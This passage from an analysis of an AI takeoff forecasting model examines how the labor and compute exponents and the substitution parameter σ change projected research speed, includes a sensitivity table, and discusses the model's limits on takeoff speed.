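| Compute exponent 0.5 | 1.11 | 2.1 | 10 |
| Compute exponent 0.8 | 1.11 | 2.1 | 23 |
| σ = 0.71, same ceiling | 1.22 | 3.9 | 12 |
| σ = 0.71, same weight on compute | 1.11 | 1.9 | 15 |

In the first stage, the labor exponent has little effect on the date. When AI multiplies coding labor by 1.8, research goes between 7% and 16% faster for exponents from 0.3 to 0.7. AI's contribution grows before coding is fully automated, so the total effect on the date would be larger, but the time-horizon trend and the growth in chips still drive much of the progress. The labor exponent matters more at the start of takeoff, once coding labor has grown a hundredfold.

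By contrast, the compute exponent affects progress only when the number of chips changes, so it matters for projecting a date several years away or a slow takeoff. It has little effect on a takeoff lasting a few months, because the laboratory's supply of chips barely grows in that time.

The two rows for σ raise the same problem as the choice between fixing r and fixing β. Lowering σ from 0.87 to 0.71 makes labor and compute harder to substitute for each other, which should make extra coders less useful. If the weight on compute is held fixed, throughput does drop, from 2.1 to 1.9, and the ceiling falls from 20 to 3.2. But the developers set the ceiling by judgment and derive the weight from it. To keep the ceiling at 20 with the lower σ, they would have to reduce the weight on compute from 0.63 to 0.30, which makes coding labor count for more and raises throughput to 3.9. A sensitivity test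 of σ could therefore point either way, depending on whether the modeler fixes the weight or the ceiling.

None of these changes affects the condition for a taste-only singularity, which nearly all of the fastest takeoffs need. A higher exponent on coding labor can still shorten the second stage by helping the laboratory get there sooner.

The published probabilities come from simulations that vary the parameters together. With Lifland's parameters, the simulated outcomes range from a takeoff that takes months to one that stalls until the laboratory gets more chips. Kokotajlo called this the best existing model of an intelligence explosion but trusted it less on takeoff speed than on dates. One reason for that caution is that, in the table, choices that hardly matter at today's level of AI assistance change the pace of research more than twofold when labor has grown a hundredfold.
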